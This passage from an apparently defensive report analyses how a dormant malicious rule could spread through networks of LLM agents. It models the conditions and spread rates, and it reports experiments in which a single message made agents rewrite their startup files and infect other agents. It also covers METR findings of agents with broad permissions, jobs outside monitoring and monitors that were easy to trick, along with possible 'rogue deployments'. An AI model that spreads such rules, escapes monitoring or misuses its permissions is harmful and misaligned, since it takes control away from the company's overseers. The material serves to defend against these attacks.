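The attack also has to reach many agents. A common release could deliver the rule ($R_I$), or the agents could pick it up later from a shared source ($R_S$). In either case, a widely sent message would have to trigger it ($R_T$). Alternatively, compromised agents could pass the rule to one another ($R_P$). If $C$ means that all six conditions hold, the whole event is

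$$\Omega = C \land \bigl[(R_I \land R_T) \lor (R_S \land R_T) \lor R_P\bigr],$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The formula shows which combinations of controls would stop the attack. The table gives every combination from which nothing can be removed.

| What the defenders prevent | Why this is enough |
|---|---|
| Any one of the six conditions | Every route requires all six |
| Widespread triggering and spread between agents ($R_T$, $R_P$) | The two routes without spread between agents both need a widely sent trigger |
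| Compromised releases, later seeding and spread between agents ($R_I$, $R_S$, $R_P$) | Each control closes one of the three routes |

A company leaves a route open if it checks every release but lets agents write freely to shared memory, or if it filters incoming messages but lets agents infect each other.

Preventing any of the first three conditions would be difficult, because defenders would have to find every hidden rule or recognise every trigger. Limiting the agents' authority is easier, since a program outside the agent can block a mass deletion whatever the reason for it. Offline backups can prevent the sixth condition, although they don't stop the first deletions.

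If the attacker controls the scaffold's core, the first three conditions are easy to meet. The attacker can put the rule in the scaffold's code and decide when it runs, without having to influence the model. Defenders then have to rely on limiting the agents' authority, protecting what matters most or being able to recover, and the scaffold must not control any of these protections. Matsuoka sets the same requirement, and doesn't count a permission list in the agent's own prompt or settings as an outside control.

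Matsuoka also reports experiments with AgentWorm, an attack on the agent framework OpenClaw in which one message made an agent change its startup file and infect others. The attack succeeded in 63% of trials overall. In the tests, the full chain of infection never completed when agents ran in temporary isolated environments, while the most effective written warning only lowered the success rate from 65% to 37%. Blocking the harmful command sometimes stopped an agent from doing damage itself but not from infecting others. None of the 82 public configurations that the researchers could check had isolation switched on.

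### What a spread measure above one means

The third route resembles an epidemic. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes that researchers have long modelled ordinary malware this way too. An attack of this kind keeps spreading if each compromised agent leads, on average, to more than one new compromise before someone removes it.

Matsuoka works through an example with two groups. Networked agents can write to shared memory or send messages, while more isolated agents use some of what the networked ones produce. The average number of new compromises is

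$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.40\\0.55&0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the first row, one compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. In the second, one compromised isolated agent compromises an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones.

An attack confined to either group would eventually die out, because each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other in its own group on average (0.75 for networked agents and 0.45 for isolated ones). But the groups can infect each other. Each compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.40 isolated agents, and further spread within the isolated group raises that to about 0.73. Those in turn compromise about 0.40 networked agents. Adding the 0.75 compromised directly gives 1.15 new networked agents for each original one, so the attack can keep growing.

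Matsuoka measures growth across both groups with the spectral radius $\rho(B)$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix:

$$\rho(B)=\frac{1.20+\sqrt{0.97}}{2}\approx1.092.$$

When this value is above one, early spread sustains itself on average instead of dying out. At 1.092, each generation of compromised agents is about 9% larger than the last once the growth rate settles, so the number roughly doubles every eight generations. An outbreak could still die out by chance, and growth would slow as the attack ran out of agents to compromise.

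Matsuoka then supposes that the company isolates messages, quarantines imported material, prevents agents from changing their startup settings and removes compromised agents faster. The matrix becomes

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.35&0.08\\0.10&0.12\end{pmatrix},$$

and the spread measure falls to 0.381. Each generation is then less than two-fifths the size of the previous one.

The company might not need all of these controls. If it changed only one entry in the original matrix, cutting networked-to-isolated spread from 0.40 to 0.08, the measure would fall to about 0.86. If it instead removed every compromised agent in half the time, all four entries would halve and the measure would fall to about 0.55.

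However, Matsuoka invented all the numbers in both matrices to illustrate the method. To estimate the entries for a real company, researchers would have to measure how often agents contact each other, how long they stay compromised and how often an attack reaches, changes and persists in another agent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the spread measure can't be read directly from a benchmark that tests only one step. The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently, but agents with the same prompt or model may fail together.

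Contact with other companies adds more uncertainty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a compromise can arrive from another organisation's agents by a path the receiving company can't see or control.

### No complete case

Matsuoka found experimental evidence for each part of the scenario, but no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which a dormant rule spread through many agents and led to mass destruction. Matsuoka also found no confirmed evidence of a backdoor in the weights of any released model.

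Some real attacks came close in some respects. The malicious instruction in Amazon's extension reached an official release but didn't run. Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread widely and could destroy files, but used no AI model. In May 2026, a related attack called Mini Shai-Hulud added hooks to coding agents' settings so that its code would run again in later sessions. It attacked scaffolds, but spread through ordinary code.

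Matsuoka warns against treating evidence that the parts of an attack work as evidence that the whole attack would. An attack that works in one scaffold might fail in another, and a rule might not survive each step needed to reach a whole company. But a dormant rule would give little sign of its presence, and a company that found one might not publish the finding. The lack of a known case is therefore some reassurance, but not strong evidence that a complete attack is impossible.

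### One scaffold, many agents

An AI company may run many copies of its model through one internal scaffold. If someone compromises the scaffold's update system, a single release could affect every agent that installs it, even if no agent infects another. Matsuoka therefore treats a common release separately from the spread measure, which could be zero even if the company lost control of all its agents after one update.

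Trying the update on a few agents first would catch a scaffold that caused harm immediately, but probably not one designed to cause harm later. Using several scaffolds would limit how many agents one bad release could affect, but the company would have more code to review. If the same AI model wrote all the scaffolds, they could still share a hidden flaw.

Other shared services create a similar danger. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the package service linked runs that were meant to be separate. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The incident shows how a flaw in one service can undo the separation between many agents, although the scaffold in this case wasn't hostile.

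How much damage a shared compromise could do depends on what the agents can reach. Matsuoka compares four kinds of deployment:

| Deployment | Likely result of a dormant compromise |
|---|---|
| Chat model with no tools | Misleading text, but no deletion by the model itself |
| Isolated agent whose workspace the company can restore | Damage to that workspace |
| Networked agents with shared memory, broad tools and common credentials | Destruction across everything the agents can reach |
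| Networked agents with signed releases, limited permissions, controlled memory and protected backups | Isolated failures |

There is some evidence that AI companies' internal agents have had too much access. The evaluation organisation METR assessed agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes the METR tester's findings at Anthropic, which included broad permissions, cloud jobs outside the monitoring system and monitors that were easy to trick. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own risk report for August 2026 includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents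 with access to sensitive resources.

METR was studying what the model might do in pursuit of its own goals. A hostile scaffold could use the same permissions and unmonitored jobs even if the model had no such goals. According to 80,000 Hours, METR also found that the models were very bad at key steps and couldn't yet cause meaningful damage. That finding may be less reassuring if a skilled person controls the scaffold and can do those steps. The assessment ended in mid-March 2026, and later models may do better.

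For a compromise of a company's shared scaffold to be catastrophic for the wider world, all of the following would probably have to be true:

- The hostile version reaches many agents before anyone finds it.
- Those agents can reach something whose theft or corruption would cause severe harm outside the company, such as the weights of a dangerous model or the training of a widely used one.
- The attacker has enough skill, or can get it from the agents, to use that access.
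- No check outside the scaffold stops the actions in time.
- The company can't reverse the harm or keep it from spreading.

Deleting all of a company's code would be a disaster for the company, but it wouldn't meet the second condition unless other people depended on that code for something critical. Secretly changing how the company trains its next model could meet it if the change made the model dangerous and nobody noticed before release.

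A shared scaffold also gives defenders one place to make repairs, if they can regain control of it. Matsuoka recommends first revoking the agents' credentials, cutting outside connections and making shared storage read-only, even before anyone finds the hidden rule. The company should then rebuild the agents' memory and settings from trusted records, because an ordinary backup might contain the same rule. Agents should have no access to the accounts that protect the backups. These steps could save the company's code and data, but they couldn't retrieve model weights an attacker had already copied.
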